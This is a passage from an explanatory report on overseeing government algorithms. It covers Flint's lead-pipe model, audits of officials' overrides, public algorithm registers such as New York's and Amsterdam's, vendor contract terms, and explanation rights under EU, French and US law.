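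| Second Ward, January to August | 1,220 | 46 (4%) |
| Five precincts where the model predicted most lead | 74 | about 73 (98%) |
| Five precincts with the most digs | 1,565 | about 133 (8%) |

So there were still places where almost every dig found a hazardous pipe, but crews mostly dug elsewhere. Webb and colleagues report that after the city returned to the model in 2019, the share of successful digs rose almost to its earlier level. They built the model, so they had an interest in its success, but the counts come from public excavation records.

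The model was better at ranking areas than at estimating the number of hazardous lines. In the five most-excavated precincts, it had predicted hazardous lines at about 19% of the homes, more than twice the actual share. In late 2018 Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, estimated that between 4,964 and 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines. Crews had found only about 1,900 more by October 2020, although they had not yet reached every home. An official would have been right to distrust the model's totals but could still have used its ranking.

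### The city's reasons

Mayor Karen Weaver wanted crews to work in every ward and to dig at every house on the blocks they chose. Residents had complained that crews worked on a neighbour's house and skipped theirs. Alan Wong, AECOM's project manager, said the earlier approach would have meant asking people to trust a computer model, and that they weren't going to. Their distrust was understandable, since officials had dismissed their complaints about the water while it was poisoning them. The cheap checks, which relied on small holes, had also proved unreliable. In mid-2018 crews found lead in lines that had looked like copper through those holes, so Weaver switched to full excavation to give every household a definite answer.

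These are good reasons to check every home, but they don't justify starting with the homes least likely to have lead. Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues* reports that Schwartz applauded the plan to check every line and wanted crews to go to the likely homes first. The city could also have met the demand for equal treatment with less delay in removing lead pipes. Crews could have dug at every house on a block, beginning with the blocks where the model predicted the most lead. If every ward had to see some work, the city could have guaranteed each one a number of digs and used the model to choose homes within it. Instead, crews checked homes with copper pipes in areas like the Second Ward while families in areas like the Fifth waited longer to have their lead pipes replaced.

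Not all residents distrusted the model. Arthur Woodson told the city council in 2019, "They should've been using the model" (Water Online, 2019).

Wong also said that AECOM had received only a "heat map" of the city. Schwartz said his team had offered a database with a probability for every address, and a court declaration describes five emails he sent Wong between January and May 2018 without getting a reply. The delay in signing the contract may have contributed to the problem. AECOM had expected to start in October 2017, but the city did not sign until December 28, after the previous team had left. Even if AECOM received only a heat map, one that reflected the model's predictions should have been enough to show that the Fifth Ward was a better place to dig than the Second.

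### Who had the authority to decide

The city did not have full control over where to dig. Residents' groups and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental organisation, had sued over the water, and the city had signed a settlement in March 2017. According to the plaintiffs' statement in Common Dreams' *City Misleads Flint Residents* (2018), the settlement required the city to target the homes most likely to have lead or steel pipes. If so, the mayor could have argued for a different digging order in court or in negotiations, but she could not adopt one on her own.

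In March 2019 the parties agreed to use the model again. It produced a list of about 4,000 homes, and the court ordered the city to finish those before digging anywhere else.

A year and a half later the two sides had in effect swapped positions. The city wanted to skip about 180 homes in two neighbourhoods, arguing that their pipes were too new to contain lead, while the plaintiffs insisted on digging. The city's records for those homes were full of gaps, the model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of them, and three of eight earlier excavations there had found hazardous lines. Judge David Lawson ordered the city to dig, but not because of those numbers. He reasoned that how likely a home is to have lead "addresses only the question of priority", and the city had promised to check them all. The prediction settled the factual question of where to go first, but the parties had already agreed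 in the settlement that every household deserved an inspection, which was a question of value.

After returning to the model, the city still had other problems and missed further deadlines. In March 2024 the court held it in contempt. The state then took over the remaining work and finished it by August 2025, according to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*.

### What goes in the record

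In late 2018 Dimple Chaudhary, a lawyer for NRDC, complained that Flint could not explain how it was choosing areas to dig. A short record of each override would have made that easier. It should contain:

- the tool's output, with the date and the version of the model
- the official's decision and, if she made one, her assessment before seeing the output
- the reason, marked as a missing fact, an unusual case or a matter of priorities
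- the evidence for it, or the rule or instruction she relied on
- who approved the decision, and which case lost its place as a result
- the outcome, once somebody knows it

For 12 Mill Street, an entry might read: "Moved from 41st to 3rd. Smell of burning in the stairwell on March 4, not in the data. Approved by the district supervisor. 7 Harbor Road moves to next week." The inspector could write this in two minutes. Writing only "professional judgement" would be faster, but nobody could check that reason later.

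The reasons recorded for overrides also help the people who maintain the tool. If a dozen entries in one month mention repairs missing from the database, the department should fix the database. If a dozen mention schools, it should decide whether to give schools priority.

### Auditing the overrides

In an invented example, a model ranks 100 buildings for inspection in a month. Inspectors replace 20 of them with others they choose themselves, and find violations in 6 of the 20 replacements, or 30%. Were the inspectors right to swap them?

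The added buildings alone can't show whether the inspectors' changes improved the list, because that also depends on what crews would have found in the 20 buildings the inspectors dropped. The 80 buildings that stayed on the list are a poor guide to what those crews would have found. Inspectors may have had good reasons for dropping the other 20, such as a repair they had seen, and in that case the dropped buildings would be safer than the rest.

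The department picks 10 of the 20 dropped buildings at random and inspects them as well. It finds violations in 5. If the other 10 are similar, about 10 of the dropped buildings had violations, and the swap led the city to find violations in about 4 fewer buildings.

Random selection is essential because, if the inspectors chose the 10, they might pick the ones they felt least sure about or the ones they expected to be clean. It also helps to send somebody who doesn't know which buildings the inspectors dropped and which they added, because people tend to look harder for problems where they expect them.

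Ten buildings are too few to show much, however. Finding 5 violations among them would not be surprising if the 20 dropped buildings had anywhere from 6 to 14 in total, so the swap may have made no difference or led inspectors to find as many as 8 fewer violations. The evidence is also weak on whether these inspectors' overrides do harm in general. If added and dropped buildings were equally likely to have violations, the dropped ones would still have a violation rate at least this much higher about one time in four by chance. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between violation rates of 30% and 50%, the department would need results from about 140 added buildings and 70 randomly chosen dropped ones, which would take seven months at this rate.

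The department should also group the overrides by reason. If inspectors added six buildings because a rule requires some visits in every district, a low number of violations in those buildings is a result of the rule and can't be used to assess the inspectors' judgement.

Few real studies have had a random sample of this kind. Glaeser and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how clean the unvisited restaurants were. Courts have a similar problem with bail, because a judge who detains a defendant never finds out what that person would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed statistical methods to work around this gap. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both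 accuracy and fairness.

That result is a reason to audit each official's overrides as well as the whole department's. An average across all the judges would have hidden those whose overrides were worth keeping. But one inspector may make only a few overrides a month, so it could take years to tell whether the inspector's results reflect skill or luck.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

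Many laws treat an official's power to override a tool as the main protection against its mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes on its own, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

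Green argues that most people can't do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad advice and reject good advice, and explanations can make them trust a wrong recommendation more. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Green also thinks the task is unreasonable. Governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' errors.

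Green argues that the rules therefore do harm. They reassure the public that a flawed tool is safe, and they shift the blame for its mistakes to whoever used it last. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to buy and use the system were responsible. If officials have to override a tool constantly, the city should improve it or stop using it.

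Green also finds a contradiction in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consider a defendant's COMPAS risk score at sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score, but showing judges a score is pointless if it may never change a sentence.

Green proposes an alternative he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that staff can oversee it effectively. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a process like this for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the council's approval.

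### Replies to Green

Some of the evidence is more encouraging than Green's summary suggests. When a software fault in Allegheny County produced wrong risk scores, hotline workers often noticed, although De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were better at catching scores that were too low. They clearly corrected for scores that were too high only at the top of the scale. In the later child welfare trials by Grimon and Mills and by Baron and colleagues, staff who could see a score and were free to disregard it got better results for children than staff without one. These trials are the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce. They support human oversight in the counties that tested it, but they don't show that a law can assume it will work elsewhere.

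The hotline study also partly answers the objection that staff can't check a tool that predicts better than they do. A worker who predicts less well overall can still check the tool if she notices when a score doesn't fit the case.

Other researchers accept much of the criticism and ask what would make oversight work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) examines the design of the system, the person in charge and the conditions they work in. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for overseers: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. A clerk who must clear 80 files a day may be formally allowed to override recommendations but have no time to do so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that overriding should not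 harm the careers of staff whose managers judge them on speed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) shares Green's worry that overseers can become scapegoats, and it calls for organisations to evaluate the oversight itself. A city could do this with a random-sample audit, for example.

Another argument for professional discretion doesn't depend on accuracy. Public policies often have conflicting goals, and no rule can anticipate every household. A family about to lose a benefit can reasonably expect somebody to consider its circumstances, even if a formula would make fewer mistakes on average. Green agrees that discretion is valuable, and concludes that the more discretion a decision needs, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. He would leave a decision to people alone when it needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy.

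That seems right for untrustworthy tools, but officials' discretion harms people too. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased before anyone built a model. When a tool ignores something important, Green's remedy is to add it to the tool or stop using the tool, which works better for general criteria than for single facts. A fire department could add a building's distance from the nearest fire station to its model, but it can't add a smell that one inspector noticed one afternoon, so somebody has to be able to act on that smell.

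Green's proposal would also have done little for Flint, where the damage came from abandoning a tool that worked. His process requires a public justification before a city adopts an algorithm, but not before it drops one. A council could ask for both. In early 2018, Flint's council could have asked the mayor and AECOM to explain publicly, in writing, why crews were about to dig hundreds of holes in precincts where the model predicted little lead.

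## Telling the public which tools are in use

A council can demand a public explanation of a tool only if it knows the tool exists. It can find out from an algorithm register, a public list of the tools a government uses with a description of each. Residents can use the register to check whether software plays a part in decisions about them, and journalists can use it to find out which documents to ask for. The city itself may need the list just as much. Bagchi (2025) asked the ten largest Dutch cities for the risk assessments of their fraud-detection and risk-profiling tools. The resulting study for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, found that many of the cities struggled even to work out which tools they had.

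### What an entry should contain

For the invented fire model that ranked 12 Mill Street, a useful entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Finds buildings where inspectors are likely to discover a serious fire hazard |
| Decision affected | The order in which crews visit 6,200 buildings. A score of 30% or more brings an early inspection |
| Data | Violations, tenants' complaints, past inspections. Nothing on conditions inside apartments |
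| Vendor | None. City analysts built and maintain the model |
| Human role | Inspectors can move a building if they record a reason. They moved 240 last year |
| Measured errors | Crews found a serious hazard in 188 of 400 buildings with scores near 50%, and in 9 of 150 low-scoring buildings chosen at random |
| Test results | In a six-month trial, crews found hazards in 31% of buildings on the model's list and 22% on the old list |
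| Contact | The manager of the inspection unit, with a phone number |
| End of use | Date and reason, once the city drops the tool |

A public register of tools needs separate fields for each tool's purpose and the decision it informs, because a purpose such as "improve fire safety" would fit almost any tool a fire department buys. Readers learn more from the number of times officials overrode a tool than from an assurance that a human always decides. Error counts let them judge whether the tool is worth having.

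The Dutch city of Groningen produces figures of this kind. It uses a filter to find welfare recipients whose assets exceed the legal limit, and evaluates the filter every year. According to Bagchi, the filter had flagged 24% of the cases in which the city stopped, paused or changed a benefit. A resident can conclude that about three quarters of these cases were found in other ways, and can ask whether the remaining quarter justifies the needless investigations that the filter also causes.

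### Four registers compared

| Register | Coverage | Legal force | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's annual report | Tools that pass the city's three-part test, 86 for 2025 | City law | Purpose, data, vendor, autonomy and frequency of use, but no standard field for errors |
| Dutch national register | Any public body's algorithms, 1,074 in September 2025, of which 662 were municipal | Voluntary | Purpose, data, human role, risks, impact assessments and whether the tool is still in use |
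| Helsinki's AI register | The city's own AI systems, only a handful when it opened in 2020 | Voluntary | Data, human oversight and risks |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government departments and some other national bodies. Councils can choose to take part | Government policy since 2024, with no statute behind it | A short summary for general readers and a longer technical record |

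The registers also differ in what they count as a tool, so their totals are hard to compare. The Dutch register includes software that checks whether applicants have filled in the required fields, while New York's leaves out an online form that applies fixed eligibility criteria.

Even within one voluntary register, the number of entries is not a good guide to how much each city uses algorithms. In September 2025 Amsterdam had 66 entries, Utrecht 41, Rotterdam 18, and Breda and Nijmegen none. Yet Rotterdam's audit office had identified at least 60 highly advanced, possibly risky algorithms in the city. Breda had combined data on residents of poor neighbourhoods to look for fraud, and continued although it knew it had no legal basis. Bagchi also notes that nearly all Dutch cities use algorithms for parking checks, but only some register them.

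A city without entries may still be open with the public. Nijmegen was the only one of the ten that answered Bagchi's request and released the relevant documents within the legal deadline. Tilburg had registered 13 algorithms but had no impact assessment for any of them.

Bagchi recommends making registration mandatory. The EU's AI Act will require governments to register high-risk systems, but The National Law Review (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Britain's national mandate leaves a large gap because it does not cover councils, which provide many of the services residents depend on.

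New York's law binds city agencies, but the report it requires comes out only once a year. The next one is due by March 31, 2027, so a tool that an agency started using in January 2026 could affect people for almost 15 months before it appears in a report. In November 2026, Vital City still described the report covering 2025 as the latest. Each report lists the tools that agencies used that year, so a tool that an agency drops will disappear from later reports. Dutch cities can update an entry at any time and keep it after they stop using the tool. Of the 193 entries from the ten largest cities, 27 described tools no longer in use.

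### How New York's agencies report on themselves

In New York, each agency decides which of its tools to report, with guidance from the technology office. For 2025, 58 agencies took part and 39 of them reported no tools, including the departments of buildings, finance and probation. Those agencies may have no such tools, or they may have interpreted the definition narrowly. In October 2024 testimony recorded by citymeetings.nyc, the technology office said it had invited 24 more offices to take part. One was the City Council, which passed the reporting law but is not among the 58 agencies that took part for 2025.

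Feedback from residents has already improved the form. In the summer of 2025, the technology office held four sessions at public libraries in Queens, each with 10 to 30 people. It then asked agencies for more detail about data and vendors, and added questions about each tool's autonomy, how often staff use it and whether it has a web page.

The extra detail helps readers who know what to look for. The child welfare agency trained one of its newer models, which ranks families for extra attention at planning meetings, on about 139,000 cases and tested it on about 35,000 others. According to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation, the agency made sure that no family appeared in both sets. The entry for the agency's severe-harm model gives the sizes of both sets but mentions no such precaution. If the same families are in both, the model's predictions may rely partly on details specific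 to those families, and the test will overstate its accuracy for families new to the agency. A council member could ask at the next hearing whether the two sets share any families.

But the entries also contain mistakes and ambiguities that an outside editor would probably have caught:

- The description of the caseload forecast gives its starting date as "day 14 of the prevention case". That makes no sense for a citywide forecast, and the same words appear in the entry for the agency's housing model, so somebody may have copied them.
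- The housing model helps decide which families to consider for 100 housing vouchers. Elsewhere in the same entry, however, the stated aim is to find families whom service providers can help to apply for shelter. A parent reading it can't tell which kind of help is on offer.
- The severe-harm model's inputs are described as administrative data about child welfare involvement. City & State reports that a tool for choosing child welfare cases to review, apparently this one, uses geographic and demographic data. Administrative files can contain addresses and ages, so both descriptions may be right, but only the second would alert a parent to a possible source of bias.

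### What the state comptroller found

In 2023 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, criticised the city's "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. A follow-up audit dated August 27, 2026 found that the city had carried out each of his three recommendations only in part. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city still lacked, among other things, requirements for approving AI tools and procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias.

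New York City had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for handling public concerns about them, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*. Agencies still reported their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. The city's technology office replied that its latest report listed a record number of tools.

That reply shows that agencies are reporting more, but not how much they leave out. The audit also concerns AI in general, whereas the reporting law covers only tools that materially affect the public. Even a perfect annual report would therefore not be the inventory DiNapoli wants.

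An auditor could use the city's contracts to estimate how many tools are missing from the report. Suppose she randomly selects 50 purchased tools that meet the legal definition and finds 35 of them in the report. The report would then be about 70% complete, and since it has 86 entries, the true total would be about 123. With a sample of 50, the total could plausibly range from about 100 to 150. Tools that agencies build themselves, such as the child welfare models, may have no contract, so the auditor would need to search for them separately.

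### The GUARD Act and its missing office

On November 25, 2025, the New York City Council passed three bills that it calls the GUARD Act. The first, which passed 48 to 0, creates the Office of Algorithmic Accountability. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), the office must assess the risks of tools before agencies deploy them, run a public platform for comments and questions, and set up a complaints procedure. The Council says the second bill sets mandatory standards for fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation. The third requires a public list of the AI systems that the office has assessed before deployment.

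These powers would fill several gaps that the comptroller found. Somebody outside the agency would examine a tool, and residents would have somewhere to complain. But the third bill's list may omit many tools that agencies already use, since it is too late to assess those before deployment, so the public would still need the annual report.

New York's oversight office was due by June 2026. In July, City & State found no sign that it existed, although the budget included $1.4 million for six employees. City Hall said work on it was moving ahead, but had announced nothing further by the end of August. In October, the Council held a hearing on the dangers of AI. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists city officials from the technology office, the consumer protection department and emergency management, but none from the new office. Their absence is weak evidence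 that the office had not opened, because the hearing mainly concerned AI companies. Still, the city seems to have a law and a budget for an office that has yet to open publicly.

If the office does open with six people, each will have about 14 existing tools to examine, besides any new ones. It would have to begin with those that could do the most harm, such as the child welfare rankings, and leave tools such as the Zoom captions for later.

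### Smart Check's entry in the Dutch register

A register should be especially useful after a tool fails, because other cities may be considering something similar. Amsterdam's Smart Check is a good test. In a 2026 copy of the English version of the city's Algorithm Register, the entry has the status "Out of use" and an end date of September 2023, but the rest reads as if the pilot were still under way. The city promises to decide after the pilot whether the new way of working is better for residents, and says it expects more equal treatment of different groups, better selection of cases and fewer needless investigations.

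The entry omits the result of the pilot and the reason the city stopped. The field for the model's technical design repeats the same three advantages but leaves out the type of model and the threshold for flagging an application. An official in another city could read the whole entry and conclude that Smart Check had succeeded before the city stopped using it.

The city had some basis for its claim about equal treatment when it wrote the entry, because the reweighted model had done well in tests. The pilot then produced new disparities. The city also claims in the entry that the model shows which data led to its result. Caseworkers did see the main factors along with a yes-or-no label, but Bagchi reports that the city's own evaluation found these factors did not guide their further investigation. This may be the most useful lesson for a city planning to buy an explainable model, but it isn't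 in the register.

Amsterdam disclosed a lot before the pilot ended. The entry lists the kinds of data the model used, describes how several employees would handle each flagged case, and links to the data protection assessment. The city handled the later update less well. Somebody last edited the entry on September 10, 2025 at 15:10, and the Algorithm Register shows edits to two of Amsterdam's other discontinued tools at 15:16 and 15:20. Staff were probably going through a list and updating each tool's status without rewriting the text.

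The register could prevent this by refusing to accept "out of use" until the city has filled in a result and a reason. For Smart Check, a few sentences would do:

"Amsterdam piloted this model in 2023 and announced in November of that year that it would not continue. The model flagged 408 of 1,582 applications. The city could not rule out discrimination. The full evaluation, including error rates by group, is attached."

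### Testing a tool without seeing personal data

Much of what the public knows about Smart Check comes from journalists who never saw an applicant's file. European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from handing the files over, so the city and Lighthouse Reports worked out another method:

1. The city gave the journalists the code and technical documentation.
2. The journalists designed the tests they wanted.
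3. City staff ran the tests on the real data.
4. The city returned four totals for each group: people the model rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly passed over and wrongly passed over.
5. The journalists calculated the error rates from these totals and published the data and code.

Four totals are enough to calculate every fairness measure in the dispute over Smart Check, so the journalists could test definitions the city had not chosen. They received totals from three datasets, broken down by gender, three age limits, Dutch and Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood. The totals showed that reweighting had increased the disadvantage for full-time parents.

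But totals for one characteristic at a time can hide a problem that affects a combination of characteristics. In this invented example, each cell represents 1,000 applicants and shows how many a model wrongly flags.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 150 | 50 | 200 of 2,000 |
| Non-Dutch | 50 | 150 | 200 of 2,000 |
| Total | 200 of 2,000 | 200 of 2,000 | 400 of 4,000 |

The model wrongly flags 15% of non-Dutch women and 5% of Dutch women, but an outsider who receives only separate totals for men, women, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants sees a rate of 10% for each. Outsiders should therefore also ask for the rates for combined groups, such as non-Dutch women. A city may have to withhold figures for very small groups, because a table showing one flagged applicant could identify that person.

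The method also depends on trusting the city's numbers. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have supplied wrong or even invented figures, though it saw no sign of this and the results largely matched internal reports. The city also could not fully reproduce its own work. It failed to recreate the original division between training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain.

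A city can reduce both problems cheaply by saving the exact data, code and model version behind each published figure and letting an independent auditor watch staff run the tests. If it can also release the model safely, outsiders can enter made-up applicants and see how the score changes when, say, only the number of past addresses differs. This method needs no personal data, but it can't show how often the model is wrong about real people.

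Cooperation on this scale is unusual. Lighthouse Reports fought for more than a year to get similar material in other investigations. Of the ten cities that Bagchi approached, only four supplied documents in time for the study. Rotterdam published some documents without comment seven months after the request, and The Hague and Breda had still sent nothing when Bagchi finished writing.

### Contract terms that prevent vendor secrecy

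Amsterdam was able to run the journalists' tests because it had the model, the code and the data. A city that rents a tool may have none of these, and the vendor may call them trade secrets. New York's report often labels training data "proprietary" instead of describing it. A city has the best chance of preventing this before it signs the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale.

Cities can start from two sets of model documents. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies that San José launched in 2023, publishes a model vendor agreement and a form, the AI FactSheet, on which vendors describe a system's training data, performance and weaknesses. The EU's model contractual clauses for AI build on terms that Amsterdam wrote for its own purchases. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others, and they cover audits and information for public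 registers. Neither set binds a vendor until a city puts it in a contract.

A city that wants to fill in every field of its register needs at least these terms:

- *Publication.* The contract lists the register fields, and the vendor agrees in advance that the city may publish them. If the vendor wants to keep something secret, it must identify the exact item and explain why.
- *Error rates.* The vendor supplies the results the city needs to measure errors on its own cases, overall and by group, before launch and every year.
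- *Outside tests.* The city can let auditors and researchers test the tool, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and can publish what they find.
- *Changes.* The vendor announces each new version and keeps the old ones, so that staff can reproduce a score from last year.
- *Records.* The city owns the inputs, outputs and logs and receives them in a usable format when the contract ends.
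- *Incidents.* The vendor reports serious failures within a fixed time. A bill before New York's Council, Chen reports, would give city contractors 24 hours to report AI safety incidents.

The right to publish error rates probably matters most, and it is hard for a vendor to object to. Error rates may embarrass a vendor, but they aren't trade secrets, because a rival can't rebuild a model from knowing that 40% of its flags were wrong.

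Small cities have less bargaining power than New York or Amsterdam, and some vendors may raise their prices or decline to bid. Shared documents help because a vendor that has filled in the form for one city can reuse most of it for the next. If no bidder will allow the city to publish error rates, the council should know before it votes on the purchase.

### Who reads registers

There is little evidence about who reads registers. New York's four library sessions drew between 40 and 120 people in total, from a borough of more than two million. openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam* describes the city's May 2023 online survey on whether and how residents would like to learn about its algorithms and take part in decisions about them. Such a survey can measure interest, but people who say they want information may never look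 for it.

The known readers of these registers are mostly specialists. Bagchi started with the Dutch register and then requested documents, and Vital City used New York's reports to count tools and agencies. Residents can still benefit from registers they don't read, just as the many who never read a city's budget benefit when a reporter does. The library sessions also show that a small number of ordinary readers can change what every agency has to disclose.

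Specialists need data they can download and compare from year to year. New York provides this by also publishing its report as an open data set. Other residents are more likely to want to know about a tool when it affects them. Bagchi found that Dutch cities' general privacy statements often mention algorithms without identifying the processes that use them. Putting a link to the tool's register entry on the application form or inspection notice would probably reach more people than improving the register's home page.

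### Whether disclosure helps people game a tool

Cities sometimes withhold details about a tool because they fear that people will use them to avoid detection. Utrecht decided not to describe in detail how it identifies property owners who break the rules, since the owners might switch to other methods. Bagchi accepts that secrecy is sometimes justified in enforcement, but found that cities also use this argument as an excuse, without explaining how openness would make a tool less effective. New York's reporting law also exempts information whose release would break the law, endanger safety or interfere with investigations, according to AGORA's summary, *New York City Council No. 1806-A*.

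The worry that disclosure will help people game a tool is reasonable for some details. To game a tool, a person has to know what lowers the score and be able to change it without fixing the underlying problem. The owner of 12 Mill Street can't change the building's age. If he repairs the wiring to avoid an early inspection, the city gets what it wanted. But if he learns that complaints count, he might pressure tenants to withdraw them.

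Most of the register's fields, such as the vendor's name, the share of flags that were wrong and the phone number of the person in charge, wouldn't help someone trying to game a tool. Even for its enforcement tool Smart Check, Amsterdam listed the kinds of data used, though not how much each one counted. A city could follow that example and withhold only the exact weights and thresholds that people could exploit. It should publish a reason for each omission and show the full entry to an auditor or oversight office, which can check whether the risk is real.

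Some details may also become safe to publish later. Once a city has dropped a tool for good and is not using a similar one, nobody can gain by gaming it, so the city can release its weights, threshold and results. While a tool is still in use, random checks limit what a cheat can gain. If inspectors also visit some randomly chosen low-scoring buildings each month, a landlord who has kept his tenants from complaining still can't be sure of avoiding an inspection.

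## Notices, reasons and appeals for the people affected

The public can learn from a register that a tool exists, but a resident also needs to know when the city has used it on her own case. Joan Pruitt, an invented applicant, has asked her city for help with the rent. A model gave her application a high score, a caseworker agreed that it needed extra checks, and any money will arrive weeks later than she expected. The explanation the city owes her depends on where she lives and, under much of the law, on whether the model or the caseworker made the decision.

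### Europe's right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly agrees. A city would normally rely on a law, which must contain its own safeguards. If the decision relies on a contract or explicit agreement, people can at least ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. Articles 13 to 15 also entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

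Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the phrase appears only in the regulation's preamble. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a woman, identified in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The credit agency told her it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and the score it showed her indicated that she was a good risk. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency owed CK a better explanation. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU what an explanation must contain.

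The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. The organisation must describe the procedure it actually applied, briefly and in plain language, so that people can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, telling CK, the person in the case, how far different data would have changed the result.

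An expert in the Vienna case had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor and a list of other scores from the same period. Without these, the Vienna court argued, nobody could check that the explanation was true. The court had reason to worry, because what the agency had told CK seemed to contradict the score that lost her the contract. The CJEU left part of the checking to regulators and courts. An organisation that says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must hand it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets normally block access altogether was therefore incompatible with EU law.

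This protects legitimate secrets while preventing a vendor from withholding information just by calling it proprietary. But it depends on a regulator or judge with the time and skill to examine that information, and CK's dispute over a €10 phone contract had already lasted more than five years since the 2019 ruling.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act contains two more rights that matter to someone like Joan. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk AI system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists this as a right of the people affected. If a decision involving a high-risk system significantly harms someone, Article 86 gives them the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of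 the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging eligibility for public benefits.

The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses. Those sections include Article 26, so the duty to inform people does not apply yet. Article 86 is in a later chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions neither already in force nor postponed began to apply on August 2, 2026.

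Joan can already ask for an explanation under Article 86 on paper, but it is unclear what she would get. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among the parts the EU postponed, so a court could read it either way.

The deadline is later, August 2, 2030, for systems meant for public authorities that are in service before the December 2027 date and whose design does not change significantly afterwards. A city that installs a benefits model in November 2027 could therefore wait nearly three years before the AI Act requires it to tell applicants about the model.

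### France's rules for public algorithms

France went further in 2016, with a law written for public bodies. Etalab's *Les algorithmes publics*, a guide from the French government's open-data department, describes three duties for an administration that bases decisions about individuals on an algorithm:

- It must put a notice on the decision, giving the purpose of the algorithm and explaining how to ask for more information.
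- If the person asks, it must explain how and how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used and from where, the parameters and their weights as applied to her case, and the operations it carried out.
- It must publish the rules of its main algorithms online.

Bodies with 50 staff or fewer and municipalities with 3,500 inhabitants or fewer are exempt only from the duty to publish. A village that ranks families for nursery places must still give each family a notice. The guide's definition of an algorithm can include even a paper scoring grid.

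The rules also cover tools that only advise. The government confirmed this when France revised its data protection law, in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement No 10*, which points out that the French rule reaches further than the GDPR. The strongest penalty, voiding a decision that lacks the notice, has applied since July 1, 2020, but only to fully automated decisions, according to training slides from Etalab (2020). For these decisions, the administration must also be able to explain in detail how it applied the algorithm to the person. According to the guide, it may therefore use machine learning it cannot explain only as an aid to a human.

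The rules have a large exception for secrets that the law protects, including the investigation and prevention of offences. According to the guide, the rules cover tools that rank requests for social housing or sort emergency medical calls, but not the tool that selects taxpayers for fraud checks. A French city that described Joan's model as fraud detection might not have to tell her anything under these rules. People under suspicion can therefore have weaker rights than parents waiting for a nursery place, although a mistake could harm them more.

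Asking for an explanation also takes time. Under the Journal officiel's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), a month's silence from the administration counts as a refusal. The person can then challenge that refusal, but a month is a long wait for someone behind on rent.

### The Houston teachers and due process

The United States has no general law like the GDPR. The main protection is the constitutional right to due process, and the clearest example of applying it to a secret formula involves a school district.

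Houston's school district rated teachers partly by a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its formula and code secret. The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge ruled that the due process claim could go to trial (*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*).

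The judge reasoned that a typing mistake or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and that teachers had no meaningful way to find out and could lose their jobs as a result. The district had also told teachers that it could not simply recalculate one person's score, because a new run might change everybody else's. The judge thought this made matters worse, because each score was only as reliable as all the others.

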